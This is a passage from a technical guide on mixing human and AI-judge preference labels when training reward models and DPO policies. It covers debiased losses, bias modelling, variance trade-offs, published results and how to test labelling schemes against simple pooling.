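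For estimating an average, the best value is

λ* = Cov(human label, AI label) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(AI label)]

An AI judge whose labels are unrelated to human labels gets λ = 0. For a reward model, developers can choose λ as they would a source weight, by testing candidate values, including 0, on a human-labeled validation set.

### How much the human labels count

DeDPO averages the AI-label loss over all the pairs, including those that people also labelled. Pham and colleagues show that this is the same as training every pair on a single adjusted target. A pair without a human label keeps its AI label g. A pair with a human label z gets the target

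g + [(n + N) / n] × (z − g)

With 1,000 human-labelled pairs among 10,000, the multiplier is 10. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.2 and a person chooses A, the target is 0.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.2. If the person chooses B, the target is −1.8. Neither target is a valid probability, but the targets average out correctly over the whole dataset. On each human-labelled pair, the human label has a weight of 10 and the AI label a weight of −9. When the two labels agree exactly, the pair counts only once, so the extra weight matters only when they differ.

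With a target of 8.2, the loss is log(1 + e^d) − 8.2d, which has no minimum at any finite score difference d. It is −36 at d = 5 and falls by at least 7.2 for every further point. The unbiased loss for random flips has the same problem, but at a flip rate of 0.2 its rate of fall on a correctly ranked pair approaches only one third per point. When many similar pairs share a score, their targets average to something sensible. A large network that can memorise individual pairs may instead push the score differences on the disagreements as high as it can. Pham and colleagues' convergence theorem avoids this by assuming a limit on the scores.

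Their training procedure also weakens the pull by putting equal numbers of pairs with and without human labels in every batch. This reduces the multiplier to 2 and the target in the example to 1.8. Expanding the batch loss gives the tunable version with λ = 0.5, whereas the full formula with 1,000 and 9,000 pairs corresponds to λ = 0.9. The loss is still unbiased and has no lower bound, but the constant pull on each disagreement, added up over all the times the pair appears, is 44% smaller.

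Developers can also cap the margin in the correction, as with the unbiased loss. Training for a single pass helps too, and Xia and colleagues did this in all their experiments.

The human labels used to measure the judge's bias should be ones it wasn't trained on. Otherwise, the judge will agree with them more often than with new human labels, and the correction will be too small. Pham and colleagues saw signs of this when the model in training supplied its own labels. Debiasing raised the model's score by 0.05, compared with 0.20 when an external model supplied the labels.

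### Tests on language models

Xia and colleagues tested DB-DPO on film reviews, summaries and single-turn dialogue, using language models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. By default, 20% of the pairs had a target label. A sentiment model supplied these labels for reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for human annotators on summaries and dialogue.

The researchers deliberately built biases into the judges. The summary judge chose the longer summary whenever the lengths differed by more than 4.5 words. The dialogue judge favoured text to which it assigned a much higher probability. The judges agreed with the targets on only 63% to 67% of pairs, so they were much worse than a good commercial judge.

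The table gives win rates against the starting model for reviews and against reference responses for the other tasks. GPT-6 Luna was not used in training.

| Task and evaluator | DPO, mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO, all clean labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews, sentiment model | 83.13% | 86.83% | 89.91% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.81% | 74.59% | 81.56% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.94% | 74.10% | 77.16% |
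| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.03% | 59.67% | 64.49% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.77% | 55.38% | 58.92% |

DB-DPO closed between 29% and 55% of the gap between mixed and clean labels. The 95% intervals are about ±1 point for reviews and summaries and ±2 points for dialogue, but they don't include variation between training runs, so the dialogue gains are suggestive at best. The review result also provides little evidence about systematic bias. The judge for reviews favoured whichever response came first when the two were close. Because the order was arbitrary, this preference amounts to random noise on close pairs.

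On summaries, Xia and colleagues also varied the share of target labels within a fixed pool of 14,764 pairs.

| Target labels | Mixed, Haiku | DB-DPO, Haiku | Mixed, Luna | DB-DPO, Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 67.10% | 69.50% | 69.48% | 69.89% |
| 10% | 67.87% | 73.35% | 70.30% | 72.50% |
| 20% | 71.81% | 74.59% | 71.94% | 74.10% |
| 30% | 72.49% | 76.25% | 72.86% | 74.80% |

With 10% target labels, DB-DPO did about as well as mixed-label DPO with 30%. At 5% (about 740 labels), the gain almost disappeared under the independent evaluator.

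The main gap in this evidence is that no baseline trained on the 20% of target labels alone or tuned a source weight. Mixed-label DPO simply pools the labels, and the clean-label runs had target labels on every pair. Because the judge is wrong on more than a third of pairs, either missing baseline could have come close to DB-DPO or beaten it.

The same paper introduces debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), which doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. DIPO estimates the probability that people would prefer the model's responses to those of its frozen copy, and trains the model to raise it. At each step, the judge scores fresh responses, and DIPO uses the human-labelled pairs to correct for the judge's bias. On summaries, DIPO raised the win rate from 65.58% to 69.83% under Haiku but lowered it from 67.65% to 67.03% under GPT-6 Luna.

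DIPO+, a variant that adds a term based only on the target labels, reached 75.75% and 72.21%. By default, this term doubles the weight on preferences but leaves the penalty for drifting from the frozen copy unchanged. As Xia and colleagues acknowledge, this is equivalent to halving the penalty, so some of the gain may come from weaker regularisation.

### Tests on image generators

Pham and colleagues did include a human-only baseline. They took 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets of human image preferences, kept the human labels on 1,250, and had Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, label the rest. They trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. The scores below come from PickScore, an automatic measure trained on human choices, and are averages over 15 random seeds, with a standard deviation below 0.02.

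| Dataset and generator | 1,250 human labels | Mixed labels | DeDPO | 5,000 human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick-a-Pic, SD 1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| Pick-a-Pic, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, SD 1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.71 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

On Pick-a-Pic, DeDPO clearly beat both human-only training and mixing, and matched training on four times as many human labels. The mixed baseline averages each source's loss separately, which effectively gives each human label a source weight of 3. DeDPO therefore beat one sensible fixed weight, but that weight was not tuned. On HPDv2, the gains over mixing were within the noise. Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people on about 93% of those pairs, compared with 83% on Pick-a-Pic, which left less bias to remove.

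PickScore also helped to select the 5,000 pairs. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, DeDPO's lead over mixing shrank from 0.20 to 0.06 on a random sample of Pick-a-Pic without this filter. DeDPO still led by 5.5 points on a separate measure, the share of prompts on which each method's image ranked first.

Human raters gave more direct evidence. About 20 people compared roughly 800 pairs of images without knowing which method had made them. Leaving out ties, they preferred DeDPO to the mixed baseline 57.3% of the time for visual quality and 54.1% overall. They slightly preferred the model trained on all 5,000 human labels to DeDPO, by 54.0% to 46.0% overall.

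DeDPO did almost as well with labels from CLIP, an older image–text model, as with labels from Qwen2.5-VL, even though CLIP's labels matched people's choices only 50% of the time. Labels no better than chance shouldn't add much information about human preferences, so some of DeDPO's gain over human-only training may come from regularisation or from training on more images.

### Modelling the bias instead of subtracting it

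Another approach gives the judge's bias its own parameters and fits them together with the reward. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, use the model

P(person picks A) = σ(θ·x)

P(judge picks A) = σ(θ·x + a·w)

Here x holds the differences between the two responses' reward features, and θ holds the value people place on each feature. The features w describe ways the judge's preferences may differ from people's, and a measures how much they differ. If w is the length difference and a is 0.8, the judge's log-odds for A rise by 0.8 for each unit of extra length. Unlike the scaled model with a single β, this model lets the judge rank responses in a different order from people. Its loss is an ordinary likelihood loss with no negative weights, so it can't fall below zero.

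Estimating the bias leaves less information in the AI judge's labels for estimating the reward. With one reward feature and one bias feature, the labels keep a fraction 1 − ρ² of their information about the reward, where ρ is the correlation between the two features across the labelled pairs (weighted by each label's information). At ρ = 0.9, 19% remains. If w contains every feature in x, bias can explain anything in the AI labels, so only the human labels provide information about what people want. The method therefore needs the bias to be simpler than the reward, for example confined to length and formatting.

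Du and colleagues use this result to decide which pairs to label. Their method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), chooses pairs on which the reward and the bias are easy to tell apart, and prioritises the reward errors that would most change the model's behaviour. They tested it on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, with 17 AI judges, 32 to 512 new human labels and 256 to 1,024 new AI labels.

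| Method | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Joint model, random pairs | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Joint model, matched design | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Joint model, NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Regret measures how much worse the resulting policy is than one based on a reference model of human preferences. NAOD's regret was 29.1% lower than the matched design's, which doesn't account for having to estimate the bias. Both use the same joint model, so the 29.1% reduction comes from choosing better pairs rather than correcting the bias. The drop from 18.25 to 4.88 is better evidence for the joint model, because the AI labels in that comparison came from random pairs. The differences in accuracy are much smaller.

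The label counts also leave out most of the human data, which came from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and AI labels. Du and colleagues used these to learn the features x and w. A team with that many human labels might not need the AI judge. In simulations with a small earlier sample, errors in the learned bias features reversed the ranking, so that the matched design beat NAOD.

Choosing pairs selectively can also expose biases that a random sample hides. For example, a judge might overvalue length in chat and undervalue it in code, so that the errors cancel on average in a random sample but not if a team labels mostly code. A correction measured on one mix of pairs is valid only for that mix, unless developers reweight it.

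### When the correction adds too much variance

Removing bias doesn't guarantee a better estimate. In the running example, the 1,000 human labels alone give a rate of 70% with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. If the judge's vote on a given pair is independent of the person's, the debiased estimate is also centred on 70%, but its standard error is 2.2 points. The error is larger because the correction adds the judge's own randomness, while the judge's labels don't help predict which pairs people decide differently.

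The correction helps when the judge's votes track people's from pair to pair. Suppose both sources choose A half the time, and let ρ now be the correlation between their labels. The variance of the estimate, relative to human labels alone, is

1 + λ²(1 + n/N) − 2λρ

The next table shows how many human labels would give the same precision as 1,000 pairs with both human and AI labels and 10,000 with only an AI label.

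| Agreement between person and judge | ρ | Equivalent human labels, λ = 1 | Best λ | Equivalent human labels, best λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.2 | 588 | 0.18 | 1,038 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 769 | 0.36 | 1,170 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1,111 | 0.55 | 1,486 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2,000 | 0.73 | 2,391 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 3,333 | 0.82 | 3,793 |

With λ = 1, the correction is worse than using the human labels alone unless the judge agrees with annotators on more than about 78% of pairs. The judge in the earlier reliability example agreed on 70%, so using it this way would be like discarding nearly a quarter of the human labels. With a well-chosen λ, the judge would instead give a small improvement over the human labels alone.

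Using the judge's probabilities instead of its votes also reduces the noise. If those probabilities match human preference rates, setting λ = 1 is never worse than using human labels alone, as long as N is larger than n. If the judge outputs only a choice, developers can run it several times on each human-labelled pair and average the votes.

For a reward model, the relevant correlation is lower than raw agreement suggests, because much of the agreement comes from obvious pairs that the model would learn to rank from the human labels anyway. The judge helps only if it predicts the part of people's choices that the reward model can't. Angelopoulos and colleagues' variance formula for logistic regression implies that if the model has the right form and the AI labels depend only on features it already uses, the best λ is zero once human labels are plentiful. A large reward model trained on 1,000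 labels is far from this limit, which probably explains how AI labels could still help in the image experiments.

The correction did not help in two sets of results. In one, Pham and colleagues randomly flipped synthetic labels on Pick-a-Pic until only half were accurate. DeDPO then scored 21.65, better than mixing human and synthetic labels (21.56) but worse than using human labels alone (21.76). They therefore do not claim that the correction is guaranteed to be harmless in a finite sample.

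Chen and colleagues estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. They used human labels for 10% of the comparisons, or 41 to 49 per rival, and two GPT models as judges. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with a tuned λ, 0.35 to 0.44 with λ = 1, and 0.76 to 0.96 with a correction based on two flip rates. The last method divides by a measure of the judge's accuracy, which was as low as 0.14, and dividing by such a small number widens the interval. By the usual formula, the human labels alone would give intervals 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so none of the corrections seems to have improved on using only those labels.

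Estimating λ adds error of its own. For normally distributed data and a very large AI set, Mani and colleagues prove that a tuned λ beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). If developers split the human labels in half and estimate the λ for each half from the other, the threshold is 1/√(n/2 − 2). With 1,000 human labels, these thresholds are 0.03 and 0.04, which almost any useful judge would exceed. With 20, they are 0.24 and 0.35. One λ for the whole dataset is therefore safe to estimate, but a separate λ for each small topic may not be.

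A tuned source weight is a harder baseline to beat than human labels alone. In the earlier Gaussian example with 1,000 human and 10,000 AI comparisons, the risk was 0.0100 with human data alone and 0.0068 with the best weight. A correction with the best λ would need a correlation of about 0.60 to match that weight. If the squared bias were five times as large, the best weight would only reduce the risk to 0.0091, and a correlation of 0.31 would be enough to match it. Correction works better when the judge is strongly biased but its choices still correlate with people's from pair to pair. If its bias is mild and its labels are noisy, a source weight will usually do better.

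## Testing a scheme against simple pooling

Every method described so far beats simple pooling under some assumption about the judge's errors, but developers rarely know which assumption holds for their own judge. A practical way to choose is to train a model with each scheme on the same labels and score the models on new human comparisons.

### What to compare

The table lists seven schemes worth testing. The source shares α assume 1,000 human and 10,000 AI comparisons.

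| Scheme | Setting | What it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human only | α = 0 | Whether the AI labels help at all |
| AI only | α = 1 | Whether the human labels add anything |
| Simple pooling | α = 0.91 | The baseline |
| Equal total weight | α = 0.5 | How far an untuned weight gets |
| Tuned ratio | α chosen on human validation labels | What tuning adds |
| Source-specific loss | Forward correction with εH and εA | Whether random noise is the problem |
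| Debiased loss | λ chosen on human validation labels | Whether systematic bias is the problem |

The first five schemes differ only in α, so one grid search over α covers them. The last two have to outperform the tuned ratio.

All seven should use the same prompts, responses and human labels. If a scheme needs 300 extra human labels to estimate flip rates, the human-only model should get 300 extra training comparisons.

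The tuning budget should match too. If developers try five ratios, they should also try five learning rates or training lengths for simple pooling. Matching the tuning budget doesn't mean using identical settings for every run. Banerjee and colleagues trained on every dataset with the same learning rate, a batch size of 16 and two passes. These settings give about ten DPO updates on $100 of human data and about 12,000 on $1,000 of synthetic helpfulness data. The runs on small human datasets might have done better with other settings.

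The results should also include the starting model, because a scheme can easily beat a human-only model that is worse than the starting model. In the same experiments, Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of summarisation comparisons before any training, 20% after training on 230 human comparisons, and 42% after training on 6,000.

Once developers have chosen the settings, they should train a reward model under each scheme with about five random seeds. Five tuning runs and five final runs for each of seven schemes come to 70 runs. A team that lacks the compute for this can use a smaller model, or test only human-only training, pooling and the tuned ratio.

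For DPO, developers can also use the human-only and AI-only models for a first check that takes little compute. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* that if a model trains on one source and then on another, with perfect optimisation at each stage, its implicit reward is the sum of the two sources' implicit rewards. Developers can therefore approximate the final model's scores without training it. The result differs from pooling. In the running example, a 70% human preference and a 40% AI preference correspond to score differences of 0.85 and −0.41, which add up to 0.44, or a 61% preference, while pooling gives 43%.

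One could also use the validation labels to fit a separate weight for each model's score, which needs no language-model training. If the best combination barely improves on the human-only score, the AI labels probably add little.

### How many test comparisons

The human test set should be a new random sample, separate from the validation set. Developers should compare two models on the same pairs. Write D for the share of pairs that the models rank differently, and δ for the true difference in their accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs needed is about

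N = 7.85 D / δ²

where 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², from the normal distribution. If the models rank 10% of pairs differently, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,960 pairs. With a separate test set for each model and accuracies near 70%, it would take about 8,200 pairs per model. A test with 1,000 shared pairs would put a 2-point difference right at the threshold of significance and miss it half the time.

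Annotator noise raises these numbers. If annotators flip 16% of labels, a true difference of 2 points shrinks to 1.36 points.

| Pairs ranked differently | Test pairs, clean labels | Test pairs, 16% flipped | Disagreements among the latter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 980 | 2,120 | 110 |
| 10% | 1,960 | 4,240 | 420 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 8,490 | 1,700 |

The last column matters most for the cost because only pairs on which the two models disagree affect the difference in their accuracy. Developers can therefore run both models on 4,240 unlabelled pairs and pay people to label only the 420 or so on which the models disagree. At $1.30 per pair, that costs about $550 instead of $5,500. Measuring each model's accuracy or calibration still requires labels on a random sample.

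Variation between training runs also increases the number of pairs needed. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With clean labels and D at 10%, five seeds per scheme raise the requirement from 1,960 pairs to about 2,400. With one seed per scheme, it would be about 100,000, and developers couldn't measure how much accuracy varied between seeds.

Testing six schemes against pooling makes it more likely that at least one will appear better by chance. A standard correction, dividing the significance threshold by six, requires about 54% more pairs. Naming one main comparison in advance, such as the tuned ratio against pooling, and treating the others as exploratory avoids the extra pairs.

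### What else to measure

A reward model is well calibrated if people prefer a response 70% of the time when the model predicts 70%. As with validation scores, developers have to add the annotators' flips to a noise-corrected model's predictions before comparing them with the test labels. Multiplying each model's scores by a constant fitted on the validation labels is also useful. If the schemes then look equally well calibrated, the new loss changed only the scale of the scores, and a single constant would have had the same effect.

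Results by topic are much less precise. With 300 pairs on a topic and D at 10%, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, so only gaps of about 5 points are reliably detectable. Developers should also split the test set by any bias they suspect, because the overall result can hide opposite effects. If a scheme gains 6 points on pairs where people prefer the shorter response and loses 4 on an equal number of other pairs, the overall gain is only 1 point.

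The final test of a scheme is the quality of a policy (a language model) trained with its reward model, because a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models for summarisation on labels from one AI judge, using a different prompt for each set of labels. The reward models reached 77.9% and 74.2% accuracy on human preferences, but people preferred the summaries from the policy trained with the less accurate one 59% of the time.

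*Skywork-Reward-V2* has a similar example. An older 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 93.1% on RewardBench, a standard test, and the new one scored 96.4%. Reinforcement learning with the older model lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 to 31.6, while using the new one raised it to 40.9.

People should compare the policies' outputs without knowing which scheme produced them. Detecting a 52% win rate takes about 4,900 comparisons, while detecting a 55% win rate takes about 800. The evaluation should also estimate the win rate for outputs of equal length. Lee and colleagues did this by fitting a logistic regression of human choices on the ratio of the two outputs' lengths. For their policy trained with AI feedback, the adjustment lowered the win rate over the starting model from 71% to 59%.

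A simpler warning sign is a rise in the share of responses that stop mid-sentence. When Banerjee and colleagues increased spending on synthetic helpfulness data from $400 to $1,000, Olmo-3-7B's share of unfinished responses rose from 5.5% to 17.5% and its win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%.

### Evidence from real mixtures

Very few published studies run even part of this protocol, and none from 2025 or 2026 appears to tune the ratio of human to AI loss and report the results for every ratio tested. Commercial secrecy may be one reason. Lambert notes that academic work finds synthetic preference data comparable to human data, while leading labs still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

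Lee and colleagues ran an early test of mixing human and AI labels on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one reward model on human labels from a dataset of about 92,000 comparisons, and another on the same labels plus labels from PaLM 2 L, a Google language model. They then trained a policy with each reward model.

| Comparison, judged by people | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
| --- | --- | --- |
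| Human labels, against the starting model | 74% | 67% |
| Human and AI labels, against the starting model | 71% | 61% |
| Human and AI labels, against human labels | 48% | 46% |

The difference between 74% and 71% was not statistically significant. The human evaluation covered about 2,000 prompts across all the paper's experiments. Even if this comparison had used all of them, the 95% interval around 48% would run from about 46% to 50%. With 500 prompts, it would run from 44% to 52%, which could not rule out a small gain from mixing.

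The experiment doesn't test weighting, because it used a single mixture and never varied the weights. Lee and colleagues don't say how many AI labels they used, or make clear whether the judge labelled new summaries or the same pairs as the annotators. There were also so many human labels that AI labels could add little. Lee and colleagues suggest two other designs, training on AI feedback first and human feedback second, or using far more AI labels than human ones.

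The closest recent replication is by Banerjee and colleagues, who found that mixtures mostly did worse than the better single source. Their result is more credible because they averaged two seeds and checked their grader against human judgments, but they varied the amounts of data and did not vary the loss weights.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the ratio. GPT-4o labelled all the pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels identified the ones most likely to be wrong. Humans relabelled some of these pairs, and the process repeated for several rounds. In each round, the training set included one to eight copies of every human label, a form of oversampling. Intermediate numbers of copies worked better than either extreme. Using few copies hurt results in the early rounds, and using many hurt results in the later ones, so Xu and colleagues recommend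 starting with a high ratio and lowering it as human labels accumulate.

The earlier Gaussian result, in which the best weight per human comparison doesn't depend on how many there are, doesn't apply here because it assumes a random sample of human labels. These labels came from unusually hard pairs, and including eight copies of a large number of hard pairs makes the training set unrepresentative and encourages memorisation.

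The same paper includes a version of simple pooling, in which human labels replaced GPT-4o's on a random 6% or 7% of pairs. The table gives win rates over the starting model, as graded by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Training labels for DPO | Dialogue | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| 6–7% human, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| 6–7% human, chosen by RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
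| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Adding a few random human labels helped a little, mostly on dialogue, where GPT-4o's labels were much worse than human ones. Carefully choosing which pairs humans labeled helped more, but part of that gain comes from RLTHF using its final reward model to relabel the entire dataset, which also removes some noise from the human labels. The comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the 6–7% of human labels, so it can't show whether the AI labels were worth keeping.

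Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, added labels from much cruder sources, such as a rule that prefers the longer response. On a dataset of human dialogue preferences, these rules matched people's choices only 52% to 60% of the time. Combining the rules' labels into one still improved reward models when the original labelled set was small, but the benefit shrank as that set grew. The Gaussian example has the same pattern.

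Debiased losses have done better against pooling. Xia and colleagues found that DB-DPO scored about 2 to 4 points higher than pooling, and Pham and colleagues found that DeDPO's gains were largest where synthetic labels matched human preferences least. Neither comparison included a tuned source weight.

### Using human labels to improve the AI labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* instead uses human labels to guide the filtering and relabelling of AI data. Its first stage ran for eight rounds and gathered about a million comparisons. Whenever language models label a pair, their prompt includes up to eight similar pairs with human labels, so that the models can copy the annotators' standards.

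The second stage processes tens of millions of public comparisons without further human work. The language models relabel a pair only if the best reward model from the first stage disagrees with its existing label. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified comparisons, provides another check. The pipeline kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs. An experimental version of the final model also trained on some of the rejected pairs with their labels reversed.

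The developers measured the effect of human guidance over the eight rounds of the first stage, using an average of reward model benchmarks.

| Training data after eight rounds | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Original labels, no filtering | 72.2 |
| Filtering by language models and a reward model, no human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtering with human guidance, plus reversed labels | 83.0 |

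Without human guidance, adding the reversed labels raised the score only to 74.5. Tests on a single round gave a similar result, with filtering by language models alone adding 0.1 points to the starting reward model's score and human curation adding 2.3.

Annotation quality made a large difference. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Annotators who also had search engines, AI assistants and written guidelines for each pair improved it by 3.2 points. The "human" labels in this pipeline are therefore partly the product of AI tools, although a person made every final decision.

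The developers also checked the filter by asking people about a random sample of its decisions. People agreed with 86% of its decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. When two older reward models filtered the labels together, the figures were 71% and 60%. This check is worthwhile for any team that reverses labels automatically, because at 60% agreement four in ten reversals introduce a new error.

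Simply pooling the datasets did not improve on the best single one here. The developers trained a reward model on each popular public dataset and another on all of them together. The combined model scored 68.9 and the best single-dataset model scored 69.4, a gap small enough to be chance.

These results support using human labels to improve the judge. They don't show that this works better than weighting, since no experiment gave the same human labels a larger weight in the loss. The approach also takes more work, with up to 20 annotators over about nine months. The easiest part to copy is adding similar human-labelled pairs to the judge's prompt, which gained 0.9 points over plain AI labelling.

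### Comparisons that mislead

If the same judge labels the training data and grades the results, its grades will reward its own biases. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the target labels and was one of two graders. When 30% of the summarisation pairs had target labels, DIPO scored 68.2% under Haiku, slightly above its baseline's 67.9%. Under GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in training, DIPO scored 63.5% against the baseline's 68.8%. Haiku's scores are relevant because its preferences were the target, but readers who saw only those scores would have missed the five-point loss under Luna. Human graders are the best solution, followed by a judge from another developer that has first been checked against human judgments.

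Simulated noise can make a loss look better than it is. If researchers flip labels uniformly at random and give the loss the true flip rate, a good result mainly confirms that the loss was derived correctly. A real judge's errors depend on the responses, and nobody knows their exact rate, so the test should use the real judge's labels. If a simulation is unavoidable, at least one condition should violate the method's assumptions, for example by making the chance of a flip depend on response length.

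Without a human-only model for comparison, a scheme that fails can appear to succeed. In the Gaussian example with 10,000 AI comparisons, simple pooling had a risk of 0.0174, and human data alone had a risk of 0.0100. A scheme with a risk of 0.0120 would reduce pooling's risk by 31% but still be worse than discarding the AI labels.

Weights and corrected losses can also change the effective learning rate. Without the rescaling described earlier, a human weight of 21 multiplies the effective learning rate by 2.8 under plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser most teams use, cancels most of such a constant factor, but gradient clipping can restore some of the difference. Rescaling the weights and tuning the learning rate for every scheme removes most of the problem.

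Policy training has a similar problem. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, the penalty on drifting from the starting model, and a noise-corrected loss can easily double the rewards. In the earlier example, it raised the score difference from 1.05 to 2.20. If the policy trained with the corrected loss wins, the weaker penalty may be the only reason. Developers should rescale the rewards to the same spread, or compare policies that have drifted equally far from the starting model. For DPO, they should try several values of β with each loss.

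### What to try next

Pooling is good enough if a test sensitive enough to detect a worthwhile improvement doesn't find one. With 1,960 clean test pairs and D at 10%, the 95% interval on the difference is about ±1.4 points, before accounting for variation between seeds. If the best alternative leads by less than 0.6 points, a true gain of 2 points is unlikely.

| Observed result | Likely reason | Next thing to try |
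| --- | --- | --- |
| No scheme gains 2 points over pooling, overall or on any large topic | The judge's errors do little harm | Keep simple pooling |
| The interval includes both no gain and a 2-point gain | The test is too small | Label more disagreements and add seeds |
| Human-only training beats pooling | Biased AI labels outweigh the human ones | Tune the ratio, then try a debiased loss |
| The best ratio gives AI labels almost no weight | The judge adds little, or human labels are plentiful | Improve the judge with human-labelled examples, or stop buying AI labels |
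| AI-only training beats every mixture | Human labels are noisy, or cover different prompts | Check agreement between annotators and compare the prompts |
| Rankings are good but predictions are too close to 50% | Random flips | Forward correction with a flip rate for each source |
| Margins keep growing while validation loss rises | Overcorrection or memorisation | Lower the assumed flip rates and stop earlier |
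| Accuracy is poor where people prefer the shorter response | The judge favours length | A debiased loss, or separate flip rates for longer and shorter responses |
| The average improves but one topic gets worse | The judge's reliability varies by topic | Separate weights or flip rates for that topic |
| Very different weights give the same model | The model has memorised the labels | Fewer passes over the data |
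| Reward model accuracy rises but the policy doesn't improve | Reward scale, or responses unlike the training pairs | Match the drift from the starting model, then label pairs of the policy's own responses |
| More responses stop mid-sentence as the AI set grows | Too much training on AI data | Evaluate earlier checkpoints |
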